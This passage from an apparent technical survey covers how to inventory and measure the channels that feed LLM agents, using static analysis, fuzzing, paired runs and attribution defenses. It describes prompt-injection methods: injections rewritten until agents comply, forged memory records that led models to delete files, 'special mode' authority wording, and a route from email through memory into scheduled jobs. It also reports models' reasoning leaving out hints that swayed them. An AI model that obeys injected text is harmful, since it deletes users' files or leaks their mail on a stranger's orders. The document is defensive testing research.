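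The categories are also too broad to serve as an inventory. In one attack Shahriar and colleagues describe, researchers altered part of a desktop wallpaper. The agent captured it in a screenshot during an unrelated task, and the altered image took control of the agent. Wallpaper is part of the environment, but a designer who listed "screen" might never think of it. And because the list covers attacks, it leaves out ambient data such as the date or the order of search results.

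Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, offers a similar list but adds what an attacker needs to use each route and where the effect persists. For example, someone who can change a document collection can plant text that lasts as long as the collection's index does. An inventory needs both kinds of information.

### Reading the agent's program

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that applies it to agents built with standard frameworks. In the paper's example, a user asks for recent updates on a subject and wants someone notified by email. A research agent can search the web but can't send email. It can hand the task to a second agent, which can send email with approval, and the two agents share a stored session.

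The code that defines these agents contains no ordinary function call from the web search to the email tool, so a conventional analysis could miss the connection. AgentFlow finds it in three stages:

1. It recognises the framework's commands for creating agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and approval rules.
2. It traces each name back to its definition. The email tool in the second agent's tool list, for example, leads back to the line that requires approval.
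3. It draws a graph of which parts belong together, which agents can call which tools or other agents, and where information can flow.

The finished graph has a path from the web search to the first agent, then through the shared session to the agent that sends email. The graph includes every path the program permits, whether or not the model would ever use it.

AgentFlow then uses the graph for taint-style analysis, which marks information from a risky source as tainted and follows it through the program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. AgentFlow reports a risk when a prompt can influence an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the influenced information can enter that tool's inputs.

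Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 programs from GitHub and found such risks in 238. The paths ended in tools that could send information elsewhere (129 programs), access files (74), query databases (42) or run commands and code (41). Some programs had more than one kind.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but AgentFlow had overestimated the danger of the tool at the end, such as a calculator that could not run general code. Those 25 reports are still useful for an inventory because the channels exist, even if little harm can come through them today.

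AgentFlow's misses are harder to judge. The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found risks in nine. The causes of these misses included tools attached only at runtime and custom code wrapped around commands. At that rate, if there were 3,000 unreported agents with powerful tools, AgentFlow would have missed about 270 agents with risks.

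Wang and colleagues designed AgentFlow for Python programs that use one of five frameworks, and they exclude finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. A more basic limit of using source code to find channels is that it can show that an agent reads a mailbox, but not who can send mail to it.

### Bills of materials for agents

Many software suppliers publish a bill of materials, which lists the packages in their product so that customers can check them for known flaws. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, proposes extending the idea to agents, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its prompts and the servers it connects to. These are the main fields:

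| Part of the agent | What the bill records |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, provider and version; a hash of its weights or a certificate from the provider; fine-tuning data; alignment method |
| Instructions and memory | Hash and origin of the system prompt; hash of the initial memory |
| Tools and MCP servers | Name, version, hash, permissions, signature, date of the last security review |
| Software packages | Name, version, licence, known vulnerabilities |

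A hash is a short code computed from a file or text. Changing even one character of the system prompt changes its hash, so an unannounced edit is easy to detect. Chu's proposal is not a ratified standard, and Chu lists generating these bills automatically as an open problem.

AgentFlow can produce part of such a bill from source code. In a test on 100 programs, it listed 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. A competing tool produced a longer list of 3,615 items, but it included no agents, tools or prompts.

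Chu's fields would record that the travel assistant has an email tool with permission to read the inbox, but not that any stranger can write to that inbox. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) comes closer, with fields for how far to trust each data source, how long the agent keeps memories, what it can do without a person's approval, and whether its logs would allow investigators to reconstruct an incident. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents. It is still mainly a record of what an agent is authorized to do, so designers would have to add file names, error messages and list order themselves.

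### Running the agent

A simple form of dynamic discovery is to save the agent's whole context during ordinary tasks and ask who could have written each passage. On the Lisbon workshop task, this would reveal the bill reminder and the names of the files in Trips, even if nobody had thought of them as inputs. A complete log contains everything that reached the model during that run, but nothing from channels that were empty.

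To find rarer behaviour, testers can use fuzzing, which means running a program many times on altered inputs. A conventional fuzzer keeps an input for further alteration if it makes the program execute a new branch of code. This works poorly for agents, because the surrounding program may execute the same code whether the model chooses to read a file or overwrite one. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, therefore use the sequence of tool calls as the signal:

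1. VeriGrey puts an injected instruction in a place that the agent will read, runs the user's task and records every tool call.
2. If the injection fails, a language model rewrites it, using the failed text and the recorded calls. The new version presents the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task.
3. If a new version succeeds, VeriGrey saves it as a vulnerability. If it fails but produces a sequence of tool calls not seen before, VeriGrey keeps it for further rewriting.
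4. Versions that lead to a new tool, or to a new step from one tool to another, get more rewrites.

On AgentDojo, VeriGrey had up to 100 runs for each user task. With GPT-4.1, it made the agent carry out 70.7% of the attacker's tasks at least once, compared with 37.7% for a simpler fuzzer that ignored tool calls and rewrote injections without linking them to the user's task. Without feedback from tool calls, VeriGrey's rate fell to 59.6% overall and from 43.3% to 21.6% on the hardest tasks, where the feedback mattered most. These rates show whether a fuzzer found a working attack within its runs, not how often that attack would work on a single attempt.

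VeriGrey also achieved nine of ten attack goals against Gemini CLI, and the simpler fuzzer achieved six. Three goals that only VeriGrey achieved exploited a gap in the agent's restrictions. Many of the agent's tools could work only inside the project folder, but its command line could reach the rest of the computer. VeriGrey failed to get the agent to schedule a recurring download because it first had to install a scheduling program, and no version of the injection led the agent to do so.

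In a third test, Zhang and colleagues tried ten malicious skills from OpenClaw's public registry on three models. As published, only one skill worked on each model. After up to 20 runs per skill, altered versions of ten worked on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. A channel that resists one fixed attack may therefore still be open to a reworded version.

VeriGrey's main limitation for an inventory is that the researchers chose the injection points in advance, so it finds new behaviour only through channels they already knew about. They also left out attacks that use memory to carry over into later sessions.

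Testers can combine taint-style analysis with fuzzing to run the code paths that look dangerous. Shahriar and colleagues report that one such tool, AgentFuzz, found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agents, with no false alarms. AgentFuzz looks for classic software flaws, such as text that ends up running as a command or a database query, so it would not report an assistant that books the wrong hotel.

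### Following the chains

Some channels can be found only by considering several ordinary operations together. Security engineers met this problem decades ago with covert channels, in which two programs pass information through something that was never meant to hold data. For instance, one program might lock and unlock a file while another checks whether it is locked.

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a systematic way to look for unintended channels. Engineers make a table with a row for every attribute of every shared resource and a column for every operation. They mark a cell R if the operation refers to the attribute and M if the operation can modify it. A row with both an R and an M is a possible channel.

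They then trace indirect references. Suppose logging in refers to the password file and modifies a list of active users, and a second operation refers to that list. The second operation could pick up information from the password file without referring to it directly. The engineers therefore add an R for the password file to the second operation's column, and repeat the process until there is nothing left to add.

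The same method works on an agent with memory and a scheduler. This table covers four operations, and the marks in brackets are the ones that following the chains adds:

| What the agent stores | Receive an email | Summarise it in memory | Set up a scheduled job | Run the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | M | R | (R) | (R) |
| Memory notes | | M | R | (R) |
| Scheduled jobs | | | M | R |

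Running a job refers to the stored jobs. Setting up a job modifies them and refers to memory notes, so "Run the job" gets an R for memory notes. Summarising an email modifies memory notes and refers to the email's text, so setting up a job and running it both get an R for email text. A stranger can trigger the summary by sending an email. The top right cell therefore shows that a stranger can influence a job that runs days later, when the agent may not open any email. Maloyan and Namiot's health-check attack takes this route through OpenClaw.

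Kemmerer also required some way for the sender and receiver to coordinate, because a covert channel needs two cooperating programs. Someone who doesn't know an agent exists can still influence it, so designers should drop this condition when they apply the method to agents.

The other difference is that an operation in ordinary software refers only to what its code mentions, while a language model writing a memory note can draw on anything in its context, including the venue's page, the calendar and the file names. An accurate table would therefore have an R in nearly every row for any operation where the model writes something. The table still shows which paths exist, but designers need measurements to learn which ones matter. Kemmerer faced a milder version of this problem, since many covert channels were necessary for normal operation. His answer was to estimate how many bits per second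 each could carry, then decide whether to block it, add noise or ignore it.

Delays need separate attention. Kemmerer gives them their own criteria, and *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, presents the table as a method for stored information only. Timing can affect agents too. For example, if the venue's page loads too slowly, the travel assistant might take the address from an old email instead.

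### An inventory for the travel assistant

In the inventory below, the travel assistant also has a memory and uses third-party tools. The last column lists what testers would change between otherwise identical runs.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What it may change | How long it lasts | What testers vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | The user; anyone whose text the user pastes | The task and its limits | Rest of the session | A stray remark after pasted text |
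| Email bodies | Anyone who knows the address | What the note says about the workshop; which venue page the assistant opens | Until deletion, or longer through memory | A request; a forged second email |
| Sender names and subject lines | The sender, within the mail service's checks | Which emails the assistant opens | Until deletion | The name, with the same body |
| Calendar entries | The user; anyone who can send an invitation | Whether the note reports the days as free | Until deletion | The title of an unrelated entry |
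| Venue's web page and images | The venue, its advertisers, visitors who post reviews | The address in the note | Rest of the session | A banner; text that appears when an image shrinks |
| File names in Trips | The user, colleagues with access, programs that save files | The new note's file name | Until someone renames the file | The name of an unrelated file |
| Older notes in Trips | The same people and programs; the assistant | The new note's layout | Until deletion | An outdated copy |
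| Memory notes | The assistant, drawing on anything it has read | How it applies the user's own preferences | Across sessions | Text from an earlier session |
| Tool descriptions | The tools' suppliers | Which tool the assistant calls for a permitted step, and how | Until the supplier edits them | A request for an extra action |
| Error messages | The tool or website that fails | Whether the assistant retries or stops | Rest of the session | The wording of the error |
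| Date and order of results | The computer and the tools; senders indirectly | The date: which workshop counts as next. The order: nothing | Changes from run to run | The date; the order |
| The assistant's earlier steps | The model, under the influence of every other row | The next step | Rest of the session | One edited step |

The second column should include everyone who could write to a channel, not just the people who usually do. Dehghantanha lists a compromised service as one of five kinds of attacker, and the organiser's email account could be such a service. The column also shows which channels to test together, such as the organiser's email and the venue page it links to.

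If designers leave a cell in the third column blank, for instance because they can't agree on what an error message may change, the model's behavior during a task will determine the answer.

The last row corresponds to reflection output. It belongs in the inventory even though Shahriar and colleagues found no attacks on it, because an early mistake can stay in the context and affect every later step.

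### Why the list is never final

Kemmerer wrote that his method increases confidence that engineers have found every channel but does not guarantee that they have. He advised repeating the analysis on the finished code, because engineers cannot find every channel from a table based on a written description or a formal specification.

Such lists tend to grow because "any dynamically shared resource is a channel", as one writer concluded on Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics. The writer recalls one program sending text to another by affecting how the system moved data in and out of memory. Blocking that route would not have been enough, since the programs could also have signalled through demand for the processor or the contents of the disk cache.

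Agents use many shared resources, and other people's use of them can affect what an agent does. Suppose the travel assistant's email search returns only the ten newest matches. If someone sends ten newsletters that mention the workshop, the organiser's message drops out of the results. The assistant may then save the wrong dates, even if it never opens a newsletter. The channel is the number of newer matching emails, which few designers would think to write down.

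A log can capture everything that crosses the boundary of an agent's context in one run, much as EMC engineers can follow every wire that leaves a device's case. But EMC engineers can also rely on a short list of physical coupling mechanisms, and there is no such list of the ways something in the world can affect what enters or leaves the context next time. A command-line tool makes this worse, because its output can include almost anything on the computer. To prove an inventory complete, designers would have to show that nothing outside it can ever affect the agent, and a finite number of runs can't show that.

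They can, however, decide in advance which events require a new inventory:

- **A new tool, or a change to an existing one.** Suppliers can edit a tool's description without telling anyone, so the harness should compare its hash at every connection.
- **A new model.** The routes may stay the same while the model's ability to use them changes. A model with better vision, for example, could start to act on text in image files, which Mavali and colleagues' agents rarely did.
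- **A new data source or new writers.** If the user shares the Trips folder with a client, the software stays the same but another person can now choose file names.
- **More authority or longer memory.** Examples include wider permissions, the removal of an approval step and a longer storage period for notes.

Software can detect some of these events by comparing two versions of a bill of materials. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their records, such as adding tools or removing approval steps, and their program identified the type of every change. This tested only the comparison. Someone or something must first record the change, and people are unlikely to update a bill of materials after sharing a folder.

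Some agents also change which channels reach them. Zhang and colleagues note that the second most downloaded skill for OpenClaw lets the agent search for and install new skills as needed. Each installation can add a channel mid-task, long before the developers next review the list.

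## Measuring how much a channel influences an agent

To measure a channel's influence, testers run the same task many times, change what that channel carries in half of the runs, and compare what the agent does. These are paired runs, which differ only in that channel. For the travel assistant, testers could keep the user's request, inbox, calendar and files the same, and add a banner about scarce hotel rooms to the venue's page in every second run. One run of each kind would be weak evidence, because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the assistant may act differently in two runs even if nothing has changed.

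### A difference between two probabilities

The influence of the altered content on an action is

influence = P(action with altered content) − P(action with control content)

where P is the share of runs in which the agent would take the action if testers could repeat the task forever. If the assistant books a hotel in 1% of runs without the banner and 7% with it, the banner's influence on booking is 6 percentage points.

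*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the logarithms of the two probabilities, so its measure depends on their ratio. With natural logarithms, a rise from 1% to 7% scores 1.95 and a rise from 50% to 56% scores only 0.11, although both are 6 points. The ratio is useful for finding actions that almost never happen without the altered content. The plain difference is closer to what users care about, which is how many extra hotel bookings they will have to cancel. It also works when the action never occurs in the control runs, which makes the ratio infinite.

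Computer security has a much stricter standard. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference: one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. In principle, an engineer could check this by deleting the first group's commands from a record of all commands, running the system again, and confirming that the second group's output is exactly the same. For an agent, noninterference would mean that nothing a stranger writes influences any of its actions.

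That would rule out permitted influences such as the venue's address, so agents need a weaker rule that treats each action separately. The statement of what each channel may change lists the actions. If a channel may not change an action, its influence on that action must stay below a small limit. The limit has to be above zero because no finite number of runs can prove that two probabilities are equal. If the channel may change the action, its influence has no upper limit, and an influence near zero can be a fault.

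Testers also have to decide in advance what counts as the action. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested whether text in an agent's memory could make it delete protected files, using 14,294 trials on 29 hosted models. The rule fixed before the tests counted only delete calls that named the protected folder, and it gave an average rate of 1.21%. The rate was 12.9% when Leong also counted calls to delete a folder containing the protected one, which would destroy the same files, and 20.2% when any delete call counted. An earlier version of the paper reported only the lowest figure.

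### Where to make the change

Altering what an agent's tools return is easier than planting altered content in a real mailbox or on a real website. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system called VERA, which has a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway can pass on a tool's result unchanged, add text before or after it, or replace it. It records both the true result and the version the agent received. Each run starts in a fresh sandbox with its own email, payment, messaging, code-hosting and web search services, so two runs can begin from the same state.

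This equipment would suit paired runs, although Feng and colleagues used it for a different kind of test. In their single-channel setting, an attacking model wrote the user's messages and the tools returned true results. Attacks succeeded in 90.6% of these runs. In their multi-channel setting, the attacker could also alter tool results, and attacks succeeded in 93.9% of runs.

The 3.3-point gap does not measure how much tool results influence the agent. Feng and colleagues never altered tool results alone, and because 90.6% of attacks already succeeded, a second channel could add at most 9.4 points. The attacking model also adapted its messages to the agent's replies, so the user's side of the conversation differed between runs. The harmless runs can't serve as a control either, because "success" in those runs meant completing the user's task.

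To separate the effects of two channels, testers need four sets of runs: one with neither channel altered, one with each altered alone, and one with both altered. Suppose the assistant sends mail to a false address in 1% of runs when nothing is altered, 3% when only an email contains the address, 3% when only the web page does, and 30% when both do. If each channel added 2 points independently, the rate with both altered would be 5%, so the other 25 points come from the combination. This could happen if the assistant checks one source against the other. The number of sets doubles with each added channel.

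A gateway for tool results does not cover every channel. For example, the harness may insert today's date directly into the context. Alterations also have to be consistent. If the gateway changes an email in the search results but not when the agent opens it, the agent receives two versions of the same message, which is a different test.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, make changes deeper inside the agent. They tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report, always in that order. To check whether a poisoned document could plant a link in the report, they inserted its text just after the search step, as if the search had found it. If they had instead added the document to the collection and no link had appeared, they would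 not have known whether the model had resisted the text or the search had never returned it. They call the insertion point an injection probe. Evaluation probes at three later stages scored the attack's effect from 0 to 1.

The experiment consisted of 2,310 runs, with 21 attacks in each of 22 scenarios, all repeated five times. When the attack was in retrieved text, its average score fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. When it was in the user's own request, the score barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.44. The later stages therefore reduced the effect of retrieved text but gave no protection against a malicious user. A partial success counted as 0.5, so the scores are not probabilities. A judge model assigned most of them, and it agreed exactly with human graders on 76.8% of a sample of 99 reports.

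A test that inserts text after the search measures the influence of text that has already arrived. The overall risk also depends on how often it arrives:

P(agent acts on the text) = P(text reaches the agent) × P(agent acts on it once it has arrived)

### Position in the sequence of tool calls

The same formula helps explain why attacks often work less well later in a task, as Wen and colleagues found in AgentDojo. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks that each required three tools, and put the attacker's text in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool. The success rate fell from 60% to 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%. Rashidi also divided the failures into two kinds:

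| Tool whose result held the text | Agent followed it | Agent reached it but did not follow it | Agent finished before reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Most of the decline comes from the last column. An agent that finished its task in three steps had no reason to call a fourth or fifth tool. Among the runs that reached the text, the agent followed it in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Susceptibility may have declined, but the later groups are too small to tell, and they contain different tasks. The count of runs that reached the text is also approximate, because Rashidi inferred it from the number of tools the agent called.

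Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text in none of its runs. Rashidi attributes this partly to resistance and partly to the model calling fewer tools, so its score of zero overstates how well it resists what it reads. Testers can separate the two by logging whether the altered content entered the context, then reporting the probability that it did and the probability that the agent followed it once it was there. An agent that finishes early on a short task may also read much further on a long one.

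### The search for a severity scale

Testers of agents have no shared unit for how disruptive a piece of text is. In CS114, the cable test for electrical equipment, testers measure thresholds in units that every laboratory uses.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) proposes two numbers that resemble such a scale. The first, the perturbation level, describes how much testers change the wording of the user's request. At 0.1, they substitute synonyms, change date formats and reorder the requirements. At 0.2, they also paraphrase the request, add irrelevant details and include corrections partway through. The second, the fault intensity, describes how often tools fail. At 0.2, roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls go wrong.

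Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of tasks at perturbation level 0 and 88.1% at level 0.2. The level is a weighted count of the kinds of edit, and the weights are a design choice. A request with two kinds of edit is not necessarily harder than a request with one. The edits are also made to the user's own message, so the scale does not directly measure the effect of stray text in an email or a web page.

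Fault intensity ranks tests by how often faults occur, but not by how much harm they do. At an intensity of 0.2, agents completed 98.75% of tasks when all the faults were timeouts, 97.5% when tools returned incomplete data, and 93.75% when services refused requests for arriving too fast. Gupta concludes that these refusals do the most damage, but each figure comes from only 80 runs, with one failure in the best result and five in the worst. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 20% of the time.

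The wording of an injected request can matter more than its content. Rashidi put the same request in the first tool's result in four styles. The attack succeeded in 25% of runs when the request was a plain note and in 75% when it told the agent that it was now in a special mode. Rashidi describes the range as not statistically significant, but compared each style only with the one that invoked authority. If wording made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the two extremes (5 of 20 runs and 15 of 20) would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. Any severity scale based on what a text asks for would give these two versions the same score.

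Testers can still put some disturbances in a rough order. Mavali and colleagues' distractors, for example, did more harm the more closely they resembled the task. Testers can also rank disturbances by their measured effect on one reference agent. That ranking may not hold for other agents, so testers should publish the exact text they used along with any severity number.

### How many runs are enough

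Suppose the testers run the travel assistant 200 times with each version of the venue's page. It books a hotel in 2 of the control runs and 14 of the runs with the banner. The estimated influence is 7% − 1% = 6 points. The standard error, which describes how much this estimate would vary if they repeated the whole experiment, is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 200 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 200) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 to 10 points. The banner very probably increases bookings, but the size of the increase is still quite uncertain. Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the testers would need about 2,300 runs of each version.

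An action that never happens in testing may still have a rate above zero. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so 300 clean runs rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, after n clean runs, the failure rate is probably below about 3/n.

Even a rate that passes this test can be dangerous. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 300 runs without a failure 22% of the time. If an attacker then made 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

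1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Sending a hundred emails costs an attacker almost nothing. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an agent that ignores a message once may well ignore an identical copy. An attacker who rewrites each message could do better than the formula predicts.

The same problem affects the tests. In one of Leong's experiments, each set of 150 trials used ten versions of a text 15 times each, often with the model's randomness at its lowest setting. One result occurred 25 times but came from just 12 distinct responses. When Leong accounted for similarities between trials on the same model, the uncertainty interval around the 1.21% rate became 4.5 times as wide. Two hundred runs of one task with one banner would therefore give a precise estimate for that banner but very little information about banners in general. Testers usually learn more from 20 tasks with ten runs each,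 as long as they compare altered and control runs within each task.

Testing many channels also makes false alarms more likely. The travel assistant's inventory has 12 channels. If none of them had an effect and the testers ran one independent test per channel at the usual 5% significance level, they would have a 46% chance of at least one significant result. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 12.

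### Comparing everything the agent might do

Counting hotel bookings works only if the testers think of hotel bookings. A broader test would compare all the agent's outputs at once. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe one for text:

1. Collect the same number of outputs from the original input and from the altered input.
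2. Score how similar in meaning each original output is to every other original output, then how similar each is to every altered output.
3. Calculate how far apart these two sets of scores are. This distance is the effect size.
4. Pool all the outputs, divide them at random into two new groups, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this many times.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is roughly the share of random divisions that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

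The first set of scores in step 2 measures how much the model's answers vary when nothing has changed, and random division provides the standard for comparison without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. In the simpler hotel example, if the testers shuffled the labels on all 400 runs, the 16 bookings would divide at least as unevenly as 14 and 2 in only about 0.35% of shuffles.

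The test detects only differences that the similarity score picks up. Rauba and colleagues compare the meanings of answers because two answers can be worded differently and mean the same thing. For an agent, comparing only answers can miss the most important difference. The assistant might write the same travel note in two runs but forward the user's mail in only one. Testers should therefore apply the method to sequences of tool calls and their inputs, with a similarity score that gives enough weight to a single extra call.

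A difference may still exist when the p-value is high, because the test may have failed to detect it. A low p-value is evidence of a difference, but testers still have to check whether each difference is one the channel is allowed to cause.

### What the control runs should contain

An attack success rate equals influence only if the agent would never take the action without the attack. Leong tested this assumption on ten models that could call a tool to delete files. In one set of trials, the agent's memory contained a forged record that claimed authority and ordered a deletion. In another, it contained a neutral maintenance note that asked for nothing. The four models that always obeyed the forged record reacted to the neutral note very differently:

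| Model | Deleted after the forged record | Deleted after the neutral note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 150 of 150 | 84 of 150 | 44 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 150 of 150 | 79 of 150 | 47 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 100 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 100 points |

More than half of GPT-4.1-mini's deletions might have happened without the forged records. Attack success rate alone hides this, making all four models look equally susceptible to forged authority. GPT-4.1-mini's main problem in this set-up was its readiness to use the delete tool at all, which a better filter for forged records would not fix.

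In a further control, Leong replaced the forged record with a casual request from a colleague, who claimed no authority but explained that the folder held old files. All ten models deleted files after reading this request, each in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six of them, including both Claude models, did so more often than after the forged record, so for these six a polite reason was more effective than a claim of authority. Leong does not count these deletions as policy violations, because the system prompt did not forbid deletion and nothing in memory told the agent to keep the files.

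The best control depends on the question. An empty channel shows the total effect of the content, neutral text of the same length separates out the effect of length, and text with the same facts but no request isolates the effect of the request.

Altered and control runs should also alternate within one session, because the company behind a hosted model can change it at any time. Leong ran the neutral note three days after the forged record, which left time for such a change. Other details of the set-up have to match too. GPT-5.5 deleted files in 28 of 150 trials on 5 October 2026. Two days later, Leong used a different forged record and put it in a different part of the context, and the model deleted files in all 150 trials.

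### Tracing a single tool call

Paired runs measure an average. A user whose assistant is about to send an email needs to know what caused that particular email. He and colleagues' AttriGuard tries to answer this while the agent is running, by repeating one step with altered content:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. Another model rewrites the tool results so far. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports. "You should send the report", for example, becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
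3. The agent repeats the same step with the rewritten results. Its earlier actions stay the same, so the two versions can't drift apart for unrelated reasons.
4. If the agent proposes the same call again, AttriGuard allows it. If it no longer proposes that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If only the inputs differ, a judge model decides.

The rewritten results are a control that keeps the facts and weakens the commands. If a call disappears, the commands were probably causing it.

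In tests by He and colleagues on four models in AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of standard attacks to almost zero. An attacker who knew how it worked and could make 200 attempts per case succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases with Gemini-2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama3.3-70B. AttriGuard also made tasks take about three times as long, increasing the time from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama.

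With only one repetition, a harmless call sometimes fails to reappear by chance. If each call had a 2% chance of this, a task with 18 calls would have about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Llama's completion rate fell by roughly 20% on AgentDojo's travel tasks, some of which require up to 18 calls.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version that repeats a step under up to four conditions, combining two versions of the user's message with two versions of the tool results. The message is either the user's real request or a fixed question that asks the model which passages in the tool results, if any, are meant to direct it. The tool results are either complete or have those passages removed.

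In one example, the user wanted to add a lunch event to their calendar, and a calendar entry contained hidden instructions to read and forward the user's mail. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and creating the event. It still proposed both actions when AgentSentry removed the instructions, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent then proposed reading the unread mail. It did not propose this when given the cleaned calendar entry, so AgentSentry blocked the call and let the agent finish the task using the cleaned text.

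None of 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested. They calculate that the true success rate could be as high as 0.39%, which would give an attacker a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks and roughly doubled the running time. On a set of longer tasks, in which the attacker's text took effect after a delay or was spread over several sources, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

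Zhang and colleagues also tested AttriGuard and got worse results than He and colleagues reported. The average attack success rate ranged from 1.5% to 7.3%, and AttriGuard intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. The results are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used different models and were evaluating a competitor to their own system.

Forged facts are harder to trace than commands. In a further test, 19 attacks designed to defeat AgentSentry worked without it, and 2 of them still worked with it. Both put a false recipient in the tool results as ordinary data, so there was no instruction for AgentSentry to remove. AttriGuard's rewriting step is designed to keep facts, because agents need them. To measure the influence of a forged sender's name, testers have to change the name itself and run the task again.

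### Asking the model what influenced it

He et al. reject the much easier approach of asking the agent why it acted, because text that has misled a model can also shape its explanation. They do not test this claim, but other researchers have compared models' explanations with the measured influence of the input.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases. The models date from early 2025 and were answering exam questions, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

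Leong's results from October 2026 suggest that a model's explanation can wrongly reject a neutral input or wrongly accept a forged one. When told to analyse its context before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the neutral maintenance note as fabricated or unverifiable in all 150 trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 101. The request to look for problems had apparently made both Claude models suspicious. With a different instruction, GPT-4.1-mini examined the forged record, found it plausible and deleted the files in all 150 trials.

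Asking an agent about an input can also change the behaviour that testers are trying to explain. GPT-5.4 deleted files in all 150 trials when it received the forged record alone, and in none when Leong told it to analyse the record first. For GPT-4.1-mini, the number of trials with deletions fell from 150 to 6 with one version of this instruction and stayed at 150 with another. The agent's explanation may therefore describe a decision that it would not have made if it had not been asked.

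Automated scoring of explanations adds another source of error. Leong's original program searched for phrases such as "fabricated" and counted GPT-4.1-mini as having recognised the forgery in nearly every trial. In a repeat of the experiment that kept the full responses, the model typically wrote that there was no indication of a fabricated claim. Two judge models did not agree on a real detection in any of the 150 responses.

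A model's answer can still help identify what to test. AgentSentry, for example, asks the model which passages are meant to direct it, removes them, and checks whether the proposed action disappears.

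## What attack tests on agents have found

In an attack test, people or programs put text where an agent will read it and count how often the agent does what the attacker wants. The main tests published in 2026 report attack success rates from 0.5% to 91.4%. Rates vary a great deal between models and between tests. The same model can carry out the attacker's action less than 3% of the time in one test and more than 40% in another.

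### Four tests and their results

The largest test was a public competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a task and left one passage for the contestant to write, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the contestant had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

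In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked OpenClaw, the continuously running assistant that Maloyan and Namiot also studied. They installed it on a live virtual server and gave it a browser, test accounts for email and three chat services, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Their 169 cases combine seven channels, 12 ways of presenting an attack and five goals, such as turning off the firewall or sending a summary of the inbox to a stranger.

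*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, the shopping benchmark behind the product-image test that Rijo describes. The attacker is an ordinary participant in an online shop who can write reviews, give ratings and describe products, but can't change the site itself. Wang and colleagues tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with two models each.

*FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard from the AI security company PromptArmor, includes the newest models. PromptArmor took professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in the real world. The attackers' goals include data theft and ransomware.

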